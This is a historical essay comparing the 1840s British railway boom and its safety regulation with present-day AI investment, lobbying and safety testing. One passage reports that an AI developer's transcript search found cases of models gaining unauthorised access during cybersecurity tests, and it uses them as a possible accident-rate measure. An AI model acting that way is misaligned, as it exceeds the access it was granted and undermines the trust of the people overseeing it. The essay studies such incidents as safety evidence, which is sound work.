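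The best figures on MPs' railway investments come from subscriber lists printed by Parliament, which covered subscriptions above £2,000. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage find 42 MPs who had subscribed to new railways in the 1845 list and 120 in the 1846 list, almost a fifth of the House. They estimate that a subscriber needed about £100 to £200 in cash to get onto the list, since the first payment was usually only 5 to 10 per cent of the subscription.

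Parliament kept MPs off the committees for lines in which they or their constituents had an interest. But two MPs could still each approve the other's railway. In 1846 Viscount Pollington sat on the committee for a line through Guildford. The town's MP, Ross Mangles, had several thousand pounds invested in the line. Mangles sat on the committee for a line that would benefit Pollington's constituency, Pontefract, and both lines passed.

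Nobody can show that these two MPs traded votes. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage mapped every opportunity for such trades, including those among three MPs, and tested whether an MP's favoured lines did better when those of his possible trading partners did well. They did, and the effect was large enough to suggest that vote trading accounted for about a quarter of the railways approved in the two sessions. Companies that could have benefited from a trade later had lower market values than the others.

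The estimate is indirect because the committees did not record individual votes. Good railways might also have succeeded whoever judged them, so for 1845 the researchers used the Railway Board's recommendations as a measure of quality, and the result held. There is no such check for 1846.

Investors and local interests therefore probably affected which lines Parliament approved. There is less evidence that they also kept safety law weak. Peel wrote privately to Dalhousie that he had seen powerful companies canvassing MPs, few of whom had read a word of the evidence. The Spectator suspected in March 1846 that ministers had avoided regulating the railways because a quarrel might endanger their greatest measure, presumably the repeal of the Corn Laws. Both comments concern railway business in general, not inspection or accidents.

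Other evidence weakens the case that shareholders drove the opposition to the Railway Board. The 1844 committee that proposed the Board had twelve railway members. The established companies may have hoped that it would protect them from new competitors, and several MPs complained that it did. Brougham, Sibthorp and Thomas Gisborne all attacked the Board, and all said they did not invest in railways. William Ewart, who had asked the government to let the families of people killed in accidents claim compensation, had opposed the Board from the beginning. He thought traffic was the last thing a government board should regulate.

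These men seem to have been sincere. Many of their contemporaries also believed that state control would make companies feel less responsible for safety. Railway money probably helped that belief prevail, but it would have had plenty of support in Parliament even if no members had owned railway shares.

### The Commissioners of Railways

After the merit reports ended, Parliament had more Bills than ever and less help with them. In 1846 another Commons committee, under James Morrison, called for a government department with enough standing to supervise the railways. An Act that August created the Commissioners of Railways, a separate body whose president, Edward Strutt, was an MP. This addressed the complaint that junior officials had been deciding the fate of major companies.

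The Commissioners took over the Board of Trade's inspectors and existing powers but gained little else. They could not order repairs to a working railway or set its fares, and they had no general duty to advise on which lines Parliament should approve. An 1847 Bill to widen their powers did not pass. After the Dee Bridge fell that May, Strutt could only ask companies to prop up their iron bridges.

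The case for a separate department had rested on the boom, and it weakened when the boom ended and promoters brought fewer Bills. MPs began to question the expense. When Strutt left in 1848, Labouchere, the president of the Board of Trade, also became head of the Commissioners. He had told the Commons in 1845 that a separate railway tribunal was a mistake and that the Board of Trade should do the work itself. An Act of 1851 abolished the Commissioners and transferred their work to the Board.

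The number of new Bills was a poor measure of how much supervision the railways needed. Most of the lines approved in the boom opened while the Commissioners were in office, and the lines kept carrying passengers after 1851.

### AI money in American politics

AI companies are also trying to influence the people who might regulate them. OpenAI's spending on US federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave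 $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

The main dispute has been over pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget Bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. This would probably have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were not yet law. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to a defence Bill later that year. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. His executive order could not repeal state laws, and SB 53 took effect the following month.

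The Senate vote is a reason not to judge influence by spending alone, although most of the election money arrived after the vote. Companies can also be sincere in their views, as in 1845. A developer that has to follow different rules in fifty states has a real difficulty, even if it also hopes for weak rules from Congress.

Financial interests inside government are easier to compare with the 1840s. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had kept 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks had ethics waivers from the White House and denied any conflict of interest. Captain O'Brien, whose Board could only advise, had sold everything within six weeks of accepting his post. An MP in 1845 could not sit on the committee for a railway in which he held shares, whereas members of Congress in 2025 could own shares in AI companies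 while voting on AI laws, as long as they disclosed their trades.

The US government has become an investor itself. In August 2025 it agreed to take roughly 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, about a tenth of the company, for $8.9 billion. That December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its advanced AI chips to China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The government therefore earns money from such a sale only if its own department decides that the sale is safe. This could affect the decision, or lead people to think it has, even if every official acts honestly.

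### Safety decisions that move share prices

In 1845 Howick told the Commons that if a decision handed a huge sum to one company, people would try to influence whoever made it, and the public would assume they had succeeded even when they had not. Parliament was deciding both where a railway should go and who should profit from it. Howick proposed to separate the two decisions. Impartial experts would choose the route, and companies would then bid to build it by offering the public the lowest fares and the best service. Peel replied that surveying the whole country again would stop every railway Bill that session, which was true but was no reason to avoid trying the idea later.

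Taking the decision away from the Board did not solve the problem, because speculators wanted to know which projects had won approval regardless of whether officials or MPs decided. In April 1846 Dalhousie repeated a story that people used to release carrier pigeons outside Parliament to take news from the Commons committees to the Stock Exchange (Hansard).

The department's other work, inspecting lines before they opened, fared much better and continued without a break under the Railway Board, the Commissioners and then the Board of Trade again. Postponing an opening could also hurt shareholders, but the inspector did not choose between rival companies. He had to give reasons that concerned one line's works and staff, and the company could usually end the delay by finishing its signals.

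An AI safety regulator should ask only the kind of question the inspector asked, such as whether a particular model meets a requirement the regulator has already published. It could leave other officials to decide who gets government contracts, chips or permission to build data centres. Its findings would still affect the market. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, rivals had almost three weeks to try to win its customers. Once frontier AI companies are publicly traded, a single test result could change their value by billions of dollars.

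The regulator would therefore need stricter rules than Dalhousie's. It should let the company check the facts before the regulator decides, then publish the decision and the reasons together while the market is closed. It should record who voted and who recused themselves. Its staff should own no shares in AI companies or their main suppliers. The ban should also cover their close families, because Captain O'Brien had already sold his own shares when his brother's name was posted at the Stock Exchange.

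## What the boom did to safety, and how AI investment compares

In the first half of 1847, when railway investment was at its peak, 101 people died on the United Kingdom's railways, compared with 69 deaths reported by companies for all of 1841. These totals don't show whether railways had become more dangerous, because far more people were using them. A better measure is the number of passengers killed through no fault of their own, divided by the number carried.

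### Passenger deaths per million journeys

A return for that half-year, reproduced on the Annual Register blog, lists 14 passengers killed by causes beyond their control out of 23,119,412 carried, or 0.61 per million. Galton gives comparable figures for the 1850s, and William Farr, the statistician at the office that registered deaths, gives them for the 1860s.

| Period | Passengers killed by causes beyond their control | Passengers carried | Killed per million |
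|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | Up to 24 | 11 to 16 million (estimate) | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| January to June 1847 | 14 | 23.1 million | 0.61 |
| 1856 | 8 | 129.3 million | 0.06 |
| 1857 | 25 | 139.0 million | 0.18 |
| 1858 | 26 | 139.2 million | 0.19 |
| 1866 to 1868, yearly average | 35 (all passengers companies reported killed) | 251 million (in 1867) | 0.14 |

The 1841 row is the least reliable, because its passenger estimate assumes steady growth from 5.5 million in 1838 to 30 million in 1845, and its 24 deaths may include some train crew. The same method gives four to six deaths per million passengers for the last five months of 1840, but a few bad crashes could account for most of those deaths.

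Galton's yearly rates for 1852 to 1858 range from 0.07 to 0.35 per million and average 0.15, about a quarter of the 1847 rate. Farr thought the risk had fallen about fivefold since the 1840s. His estimate of 0.12 per million, which allows for season-ticket holders, is almost exactly a fifth of the 1847 rate.

The 1847 rate is uncertain because it rests on only fourteen deaths. If each death had been independent, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.33 to 1.02 per million. Even the lower figure is twice the average for the 1850s. But one crash can kill several passengers, so the real uncertainty is wider. The National Railway Museum counts four passengers among the dead at the Dee Bridge, and without them the 1847 rate would be 0.43. Ireland's rate shows how much one bad year can matter. It was 2.4 per million in 1853 and zero in four of the other six years.

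The companies' judgement also largely determined which deaths counted as "beyond their control". If every passenger killed is included, whoever was to blame, the rate went from 0.95 per million in the first half of 1847 to 0.37 in 1858, which is a smaller fall but still a large one.

Another problem is that journeys got shorter, which lowers the risk per journey even if the risk per mile stays the same. Galton's fares and receipts imply that the average journey in England in 1858 was nearly 14 miles, while Farr used an average of 9.6 miles for the late 1860s. On these figures, the risk per mile hardly changed between 1858 and the late 1860s, at about one and a half deaths per 100 million miles travelled. If the average journey in 1847 was 20 miles, the risk per mile fell by nearly two-thirds between then and the 1850s, compared with three-quarters per journey.

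The injury figures are harder to reconcile with safer railways. Companies reported 2.1 injured passengers per million in the first half of 1847, and between 2.2 and 4.5 from 1852 to 1858. They also listed about three injured passengers for each one killed in 1847, and about sixteen in 1858. Companies had probably begun reporting minor injuries they used to leave out, though accidents may instead have become easier to survive.

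Deaths were harder to leave out, but Farr found that companies probably missed people who died weeks after an accident. In 1868, death certificates recorded 797 railway deaths, including suicides, while the Board of Trade reported only 150. The downward trend holds only if companies missed roughly the same share of passenger deaths throughout.

The casualty data are thinnest for the years that matter most. The Board of Trade's report on 1856 compares casualties with passengers for thirteen half-years, starting at the beginning of 1850. The comparison therefore leaves out 1848 and 1849, the two busiest years for opening new lines.

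So the boom did not reverse the long fall in risk to passengers, or did so only briefly. If passengers in 1858 had faced the risk of early 1847, about 84 of them would have died instead of 26. But the rates cannot show whether the risk would have fallen faster without the boom. To judge that, it helps to look at how investment could have made railways safer or more dangerous.

### Young embankments and copied bridges

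A new embankment is loose earth that keeps settling after it is built. When Gladstone introduced his Bill in February 1842, he told the Commons that this was one of the chief dangers on new railways, and that companies were inclined to open them before the ground was ready, according to UK Parliament. He also wanted to let companies buy extra land compulsorily so they could correct cuttings that were too steep and embankments that were too narrow. William Ewart added that the older railways were the safest.

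Both men were speaking before the boom, so companies were evidently already in a hurry. The boom greatly increased the amount of new railway. Based on Galton's mileage figures, about 39 per cent of the network open at the end of 1848 was less than two years old, compared with about 9 per cent at the end of 1858. The danger of new earthworks is well documented, most clearly by the North British failures of 1846. The department did not publish accident rates by the age of the line, so it is an inference that the boom caused more passenger deaths from earthwork failures.

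The link between investment and unproven designs is better documented. The Dee Bridge collapse in 1847 accounted for over a quarter of the passengers killed that half-year through no fault of their own. More than a hundred bridges of the same type were then in use or under construction. If the railways had been built more slowly, there would have been fewer of these bridges to prop up after the collapse.

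Skilled people were probably scarce too, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Railway companies were hiring away the government's inspectors. Brooke (1989), in *The Railway Navvy*, found that most of the people who built the lines were local farm labourers, working with a much smaller number of experienced railway builders, known as navvies. At Blisworth Cutting, on a line built in the 1830s, the contractors had needed so many workers that they posted agents on the roads to offer a job to any man who walked past. Some of this probably affected the quality of the work. But the department's surviving analysis of accident causes does not cover the boom years, so nobody can count the accidents that overstretched engineers or untrained labourers caused.

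### Better track and fewer staff

Investment also paid for improvements. Galton credited safer track partly to the fished joint, in which metal plates bolted across the gap between two rails hold their ends in line. But the joint also introduced a danger. Near Sherburn, in Yorkshire, the rails expanded on a hot day and moved out of position because the company had not packed enough stone around them, and a train ran off the track.

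The boom may deserve little credit for this. Most of its money went into new routes, and companies kept raising capital for old ones long afterwards. In 1858 they raised £10.2 million, some of it for lines that had not grown. The boom left a bigger industry that could afford better track, but steadier investment might have done the same.

After the crash, companies became more careful with money. Lines that Parliament approved after 1848 and that were open in 1858 had cost an average of £10,500 a mile, compared with £34,243 for the whole network. Of the 426 miles that opened in 1858, 372 had only a single track, on which trains travelling in opposite directions can meet head-on. Some of the saving was sensible, since the later lines mostly served quieter districts.

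Staffing also became thinner. Average dividends on ordinary shares were below 2 per cent in 1849 and 1850, and directors were under pressure to cut costs. Between May 1848 and June 1851, the length of open railway grew by 58 per cent, but the workforce operating it grew by only 21 per cent. Staff per mile fell from 12.4 to 9.5 and had still not quite recovered by 1858.

A quiet branch line needs fewer people per mile than a busy main line, so staff per mile exaggerates the cuts. Revenue per employee is a fairer measure. It rose about 12 per cent, from about £211 in 1849 to £236 in 1851, partly because of crowds travelling to the Great Exhibition in London, then fell back to about £220 by 1855. The figures suggest real but modest economies, though they do not show that anyone died because of them.

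In his report on 1856, Galton concluded that most of the accidents his colleagues had investigated came from causes that managers could control but had left alone through "negligence or false economy". At Spon Lane a signalman had once worked for 26 hours without relief. At Longton the company did not light the station signals at night, although trains stopped there. Many companies made staff supply their own watches, so they could hardly punish someone whose watch was being repaired. On a branch near Rugby, a company sent out a coal train whose driver had never seen the line, eight minutes behind a passenger train. The coal train ran into the passenger train at the next station.

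None of these faults would have cost much to fix, and by 1856 the average dividend had recovered to 3.4 per cent, so the crash was no longer much of an excuse. Companies seem to have economised on safety in good years as well as bad.

### The people who built the lines

The passenger figures exclude the people most exposed to the boom, the 188,177 workers who were building railways in May 1848. Companies needed more of these workers as they built more, and many died doing the work.

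In 1839 and 1840 Parliament had asked companies to report deaths and injuries among the labourers building their lines. Brooke found that the Great Western and a few others sent detailed reports, while two of the largest projects of the time, the London and Brighton and the Edinburgh and Glasgow, ignored the order. After that Parliament asked only about passengers and company servants.

The Great Western's records show 65 deaths and 57 very serious injuries between Maidenhead and Bristol from 1838 to 1841. At least 21 people died at Box Tunnel, most of them from falls down shafts. Even the easy stretch between Swindon and Kemble had nine deaths in 1840. These are minimum figures because the surviving records are incomplete.

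Maidenhead to Bristol is about 94 miles, so the company lost roughly seven builders for every ten miles. If builders died at half that rate on later lines, about 400 died building the 1,182 miles that opened in 1848. This estimate is crude, since some lines needed much more tunnelling than others, but even a large error would leave it far above the number of passengers killed through no fault of their own, who were dying at a rate of about 28 a year in 1847.

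Many of the deaths were easy to prevent. In November 1841 three people died in an explosion at Wickwar Tunnel, north of Bristol, where the contractor had been keeping gunpowder in the blacksmith's shop. Prosecutions were rare. When a man fell to his death in an unfenced cutting near Chippenham, the coroner had the contractor prosecuted, but the local magistrates who heard such cases usually imposed only a fine.

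The best-known site was the Woodhead Tunnel, which runs under the Pennine hills between Manchester and Sheffield and opened in 1845. Thomas Nicholson, the contractor at its eastern end, listed 26 deaths, while The Peel Web gives 32. Nicholson was answering critics and had reason to keep the number low, though he may have been counting differently. Digging a second tunnel beside the first was much safer, with the shafts already in place, but cholera broke out among the workers in 1849 and killed 28 people, according to *Woodhead Tunnels* on Grace's Guide.

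Builders also carried some of the financial risk. In 1842 a contractor on the Bristol and Exeter Railway failed, and unpaid navvies attacked his agent's house, smashed the furniture and drank several casks of beer. They said at trial they had not eaten for four days. The court sent the ringleaders to Australia for fifteen years.

### The committee of 1846

John Roberton of the Manchester Statistical Society discovered how people were living at Woodhead, and Edwin Chadwick, a public health campaigner, took up the cause. Chadwick compared casualties on the railways with casualties in battle, which drew newspaper attention. On 30 April 1846 the MP Edward Bouverie asked the Commons for a select committee on railway labourers. According to Hansard, he described an Irish line where the company was said to pay its labourers monthly, in paper notes instead of money.

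The committee put more than 3,000 questions to engineers, contractors, policemen and missionaries. Only 171 of them went to navvies, and it heard just three. Its recommendations in July were still far-reaching. Farnworth (2014), in *The Sheffield, Ashton-under-Lyne and Manchester Railway*, quotes an account of them:

- companies should pay workers weekly and in cash
- the law against paying workers in goods or tokens should cover railway building
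- companies should be responsible for their navvies' health, welfare and housing
- companies should be liable for deaths and injuries among them

The last, making the company liable for each death, would have mattered most. A railway company usually hired a contractor to build its line, and could leave safety precautions, such as those for gunpowder and fences, to the contractor. Liability would have given the company a reason to choose careful contractors and watch them.

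Parliament never debated the report. Brooke blames this mainly on the long struggle over the Corn Laws, the taxes on imported grain, but liability and government inspection also conflicted with the independence that Brunel and other engineers wanted for railway management. That August Parliament did let families claim for wrongful deaths, but most navvies' families gained little from this because of how the courts treated workers. Then the boom ended, most of the navvies lost their jobs, and the recommendations were forgotten.

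By the time the committee reported, Parliament was approving the largest batch of railways in its history. If Parliament had acted that summer, the new rules would have covered most of the building that followed. Rules passed two or three years later would have protected far fewer people.

### How large AI investment is

Four American companies account for much of the world's spending on AI data centres. Early in 2026, Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion that year, Google's parent Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Together, these figures imply spending of about $650 billion in 2026, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025. Alphabet and Meta both raised their forecasts during 2025, so early forecasts can turn out too low.

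| | British railways | The four AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment | £44 million (1847) | About $650 billion (forecast for 2026) |
| Share of national income | 6.7 per cent | About 2 per cent |
| Compared with the national government's budget | Nearly 90 per cent | Just over 9 per cent |
| Main source of money | Individual shareholders | The companies' own revenue, with growing debt |
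| Life of the main assets | Many decades | About five or six years for servers, in company accounts |

The AI column is approximate. It includes Amazon's spending on warehouses and all four companies' spending outside the United States, but it leaves out other large spenders, such as Oracle and the Chinese companies.

Relative to the size of the economy, the railway boom was about three times as large as the AI boom. Odlyzko calculated in 2010 that railway investment in 1847 was equivalent to over $1 trillion in the US economy at the time of his calculation. The same share of a economy of about $32 trillion would be a little over $2 trillion. AI spending could reach that level in about three years if it kept growing at the rate expected for 2026, but few kinds of investment sustain such growth. Railway spending also took years to build up, and peaked two years after share prices did.

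The railway companies depended on shareholders, who paid for their shares in instalments when the companies called for the money. By the end of 1849 the companies had also borrowed £51 million, 22 per cent of all the money they had raised. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, by contrast, have very profitable businesses and can pay for most of their building themselves, but they are borrowing more. Bank of America counted $121 billion of bonds from five large cloud companies in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. Some debt does not appear in the companies' own accounts, including most of the $27 billion raised for a Meta data centre in Louisiana.

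Developers without such profits are in a weaker position. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 OpenAI was reportedly telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may not count the same things, but they suggest that OpenAI had more room to adjust its plans than a railway shareholder facing a call. Its suppliers, however, may have borrowed expecting to be paid in full.

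Frontier AI also involves far fewer companies than the railways did. A parliamentary return for the year to June 1846 covered 63 working railways, and promoters were planning hundreds more. An AI regulator could know every frontier developer well. But if one of four big investors cut back, the effect on chipmakers, builders and smaller AI companies would be much greater than the effect of one railway failing.

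How long the assets last may affect safety more directly. Only about a tenth of railway construction money went on engines and carriages, and most of the rest went on land, earthworks and buildings that could last for generations. Microsoft said that about two-thirds of its capital spending in late 2025 was on short-lived equipment, mainly chips. If a company writes off $10 billion of chips over five years, the chips lose about $167 million of value a month, whether or not the model they were bought for is ready. A delay for safety testing would not waste all of that value, because the company can use the chips for other work in the meantime. In contrast, waiting a month for a railway embankment to settle did the embankment no harm and probably improved it.

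### Whether competition has shortened AI tests

The most direct evidence concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some of the company's staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and one person who had worked on it said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter tests, and said that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

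The Washington Post had also reported in July 2024, citing its sources, that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week to meet a launch date and invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI admitted the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 METR wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, and that more effort would probably have drawn out stronger performance.

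Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. This shows that Google was willing to give customers the model before outsiders could read about its safety, but not that the testing was short.

A company can also choose to wait. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to test it further and partly to avoid starting a race. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, but it did not prevent the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

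These cases make it likely that competition has shortened at least some tests, but how much harm this did is less certain. Companies now release models more often, so each one may differ less from the last, and automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks. But if GPT-4's dangerous abilities really took two months to find, a tester with one week would have needed luck to find them. Pasley likewise had little time to find dangers when he inspected 57 miles of railway in a day.

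The AI boom has almost certainly increased total spending on AI safety. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation that controls it announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and protection against the risks of AI, but did not say how much would go to each. The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so it could promise this much only because investors valued the company so highly.

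A safety team's resources do not necessarily keep pace with a company's growth. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then to a new team working on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was not a neutral witness, but several other people gave Fortune the same account of the computing power.

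The effect of all this would be easier to judge if AI had an accident rate like Galton's, but Anthropic's search of its own transcripts shows how hard it would be to choose one. The company first found three cases of unauthorised access in transcripts of cybersecurity tests, a rate of roughly 21 per million transcripts. Dividing all four cases by the 481 million transcripts in its wider search gives a rate of less than one per 100 million. The first rate covers models told to attack computers, while the second also includes a vast amount of other use. Either could be misleading on its own, just as Farr's risk per journey looked tiny until he calculated it for someone who spent all year on trains.

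Staffing would be simpler to measure. Railway companies had to report how many people they employed, so Galton could show that the railways had fewer workers per mile after the crash. If AI companies had to report how many people tested each model, and for how long, a regulator could see similar cuts without waiting for an accident.

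## How voluntary safety measures became compulsory

For decades, railway inspectors urged companies to adopt interlocking, the block system and the continuous brake. Parliament let companies decide whether to adopt these safety systems until 1889, when about 80 people died in a collision near Armagh, in the north of Ireland.

### Lock, block and brake

Interlocking stops a signalman from setting points and signals that contradict each other. Points are the movable rails that send a train onto one line or another. On early railways, a signalman could tell a driver to proceed while the points lay the wrong way or another train was crossing. With interlocking, sliding bars connect the levers for points and signals in a single frame. When the signalman pulls the levers for one route, the bars lock the levers for every conflicting route. This prevents him from signalling two trains onto the same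 crossing, though he can still send a train to the wrong place.

The block system keeps trains apart by distance. Many companies had relied on time, letting a second train follow the first after, say, ten minutes. If the first train broke down round a bend, the second driver had no warning. Under the block system, the company divides the line into sections with a signalman at each end. The signalman at the entrance keeps his signal at danger until the other telegraphs that the previous train has left the section. *Absolute Block*, a guide on railsigns.uk, explains that the instruments show both signalmen the state of the section, but that the system developed before there was equipment to detect trains. Its safety therefore depended on staff following the rules strictly.

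The third system, the continuous brake, acts on every carriage. Without one, the driver could brake only the front of the train and had to whistle for the guards to apply handbrakes in their vans. On level track, stopping distance is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the train's weight that the brakes act on, so a train that could stop in 200 yards with brakes on every vehicle would need about 1,200 yards with brakes on a sixth of its weight.

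The inspectors also came to insist that the brake be automatic. In the simple vacuum brake, the driver put the brakes on by sucking air out of a pipe running the length of the train, so they stopped working if the pipe broke. In an automatic brake, a vacuum or compressed air holds the brakes off, so a broken pipe puts them on.

The inspectors wanted all three systems because each left dangers that another could reduce. Interlocking at a junction cannot stop one train from running into the back of another between stations. The block system cannot stop a train whose driver sees a danger signal too late, and good brakes are little use to a driver who comes round a bend and finds a train a hundred yards ahead.

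According to Hansard, a peer told the Lords in July 1879 that continuous brakes might have prevented or made less severe 952 (77 per cent) of the 1,234 accidents that the Board of Trade's officers investigated between 1870 and 1876. Of 16 accidents at sidings in 1888, the Board attributed only two to the lack of an efficient continuous brake and three to the lack of proper block working. By then many more trains had continuous brakes, so there were probably fewer accidents left for them to prevent.

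### The argument for undivided responsibility

In 1841 Henry Labouchere, then president of the Board of Trade, proposed giving the Board wide discretion over how companies ran their railways. Sir Robert Peel, who was in opposition, suggested that a select committee examine the idea first, and Hansard records that Labouchere agreed. The committee advised against the proposal, and Labouchere changed his mind.

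In February 1842, with Peel now prime minister, Gladstone introduced the narrower Bill that let the Board postpone the opening of new lines. He told the Commons he would not seek general powers over railways. He also declined to require engine drivers to hold a government licence, because he thought this would lessen the directors' responsibility without guaranteeing that drivers behaved well. He expected public opinion to make directors more careful, and said Parliament should step in if it did not.

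Peel explained the reasoning more fully in the same debate, which UK Parliament reproduces. He argued that companies already had a reason to prevent accidents, because passengers avoided a line after a crash. A company that ignored a precaution the government had suggested would be more to blame for the next accident. But if the government gave orders, the company could answer public anger by saying it had obeyed them, and it would become less watchful. He also thought officials lacked the experience and local knowledge to set speeds or choose engines.

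Labouchere now agreed that the safest course was to leave "undivided responsibility" with directors and their officers, though he was willing to reconsider after more experience. Thomas Wakley, the MP and coroner, thought railway proprietors had too much influence in the Commons for a strong law to pass. He predicted that Parliament would act once three or four lords, or some members of the government, had died in accidents.

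Peel said Parliament would be perfectly justified in imposing precautions that could prevent accidents, and he doubted that all the railway proprietors together could stop Parliament from doing so. His objection to regulation was a prediction about how companies would respond to advice and to orders, so at least the part about advice could be checked against later accidents.

### Walton Junction

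In 1862 a fatal accident happened at Walton Junction, near Warrington in north-west England. Captain Tyler investigated it and urged the company to improve the junction. The company left it as it was, and in 1867 another collision there killed eight people.

Lieutenant-Colonel Yolland, who investigated the second accident, reported that spending a small sum would have prevented the signalman's mistake. The signalman, who had thirty years' service, was about to stand trial for manslaughter, but nobody else seemed to bear any responsibility for the neglect of Tyler's advice. Yolland questioned whether the Board should go on holding inquiries, and wrote that "a stronger instance of its inutility cannot be cited". He wanted the Board to have the power to order changes on lines already open.

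Tyler disagreed, even though the company had ignored his advice. He supported successive governments' view that companies alone should be responsible for their passengers' safety, and that a power to give them orders would blur that responsibility.

Walton Junction is strong evidence against Peel's prediction. The company had received specific, affordable advice after people had died, the situation in which he expected responsibility to work best. Yolland noted that it had to pay a large sum in compensation after the second accident, but the prospect of paying had not persuaded it to spend a much smaller sum beforehand. The person criminally charged was an employee who could not have bought the equipment himself.

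One junction cannot show how often companies ignored advice, especially since Yolland chose the most damaging case he had. The early fall in rear-end collisions suggests that companies often followed advice that was cheap to carry out. Tyler's position also had a practical merit, though he may not have intended it. If Parliament had made continuous brakes compulsory in the 1860s, companies would probably have fitted non-automatic ones and might then have resisted replacing them.

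Until August 1877, railway companies could defend their delay in adopting safer brakes. That month, the Board of Trade sent them a circular listing the conditions a safe brake had to meet, including that it apply itself if the connection along the train failed. After that, companies knew what kind of brake they should buy. Even in 1867, they had only a weak case for delaying interlocking at a junction where people had already died.

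### Returns on missing equipment

Parliament first tried to make railways safer through publicity. The 1871 Act gave inspectors power to summon witnesses. It also let the Board delay the opening of a new junction on an existing line until the company had interlocked it, but companies could leave their older junctions without interlocking.

The *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873* dealt with the older places by requiring companies to report on them, but the inspectors' advice still had no legal force. By 15 February each year, every company had to state how many junctions, crossings and sidings it had on its passenger lines, and how many of them did and did not meet the inspectors' usual requirements, including interlocking. It also had to give the length of line worked on the block system. A company that failed to send the return could be fined up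 to £5 a day.

The Act also saved the inspectors some work, which would have been a considerable help during the boom. When the Board had postponed the opening of a line, it could now extend the delay each month without sending an officer back, unless the company said it had done what the officer asked.

Brakes were harder because the companies had to agree on them. In an 1877 circular, the Board urged them to decide immediately and take "united action" (Hansard). In January 1878 the Board's president, Sir Charles Adderley, still hoped that the companies' answer would make legislation unnecessary (Hansard). The companies did not agree on a brake, and that year Parliament passed another Act, modelled on the 1873 returns, which made them report twice a year on the brakes they used.

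According to Hansard, most of the carriages fitted with continuous brakes in 1878 got types that did not meet the Board's conditions. A company could therefore report steady progress while spending its money on equipment that inspectors considered unsafe. This was visible only because the returns distinguished brakes that met the conditions from those that did not.

Later returns and ministers' answers give these figures for particular dates.

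| Date | Railways | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| June 1889 | English lines | About 60 per cent of vehicles had a brake that met the conditions, 22 per cent had another continuous brake and 18 per cent had none |
| June 1889 | Scottish lines | 40 per cent of vehicles had no continuous brake |
| July 1889 | Great Northern Railway of Ireland | Block system on 23 of 518 miles; no brakes that met the conditions |
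| End of 1890 | Great Northern Railway of Ireland | Block system on 14 per cent of double-track line; interlocking at 125 of 473 places |

By 1889, twelve years of persuasion had brought well over half of English vehicles up to the Board's standard but had achieved almost nothing at the Irish company.

### The runaway train at Armagh

On 12 June 1889 the Great Northern Railway of Ireland ran an excursion from Armagh to the seaside at Warrenpoint, mainly for Sunday school children. The Board of Trade's accident report of 8 July describes a heavily loaded train of 15 vehicles fitted with the simple, non-automatic vacuum brake.

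The engine stalled on the steep climb out of Armagh, so the staff decided to divide the train and take the front part on first. Uncoupling the carriages opened the brake pipe, which left the ten rear vehicles with no working brake except a guard's handbrake. The staff also put some stones under the wheels. As the front part started, it rolled back slightly and pushed the rear vehicles over the stones. They ran down the hill and struck an ordinary passenger train, which had left Armagh after the usual time interval.

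Major-General Hutchinson, who had passed the Tay Bridge before it opened, investigated the collision. He found that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented it, because the brakes would have come on when the train was divided. With the block system, the ordinary train would still have been standing at Armagh platform, and the results would have been much less serious. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that 78 people had died and 260 were injured (Hansard). Later counts put the deaths at about 80.

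Six days after the accident, the MP Francis Channing asked Hicks Beach to proceed at once with his promised legislation. The adoption figures for English and Scottish brakes come from Channing's question, and Hicks Beach accepted that they were practically correct, according to Hansard. The returns had not persuaded every company to buy good brakes, but they let Channing show, within a week of the accident, which railways lacked them.

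In July Hicks Beach confirmed the Irish company's record and admitted that the Board could not even make it put a guard's brake van at the end of each train (Hansard). His first Bill also covered safer wagon couplings and the replacement of dangerous level crossings. It met too much opposition, so he withdrew it and brought in a shorter one, which became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the accident.

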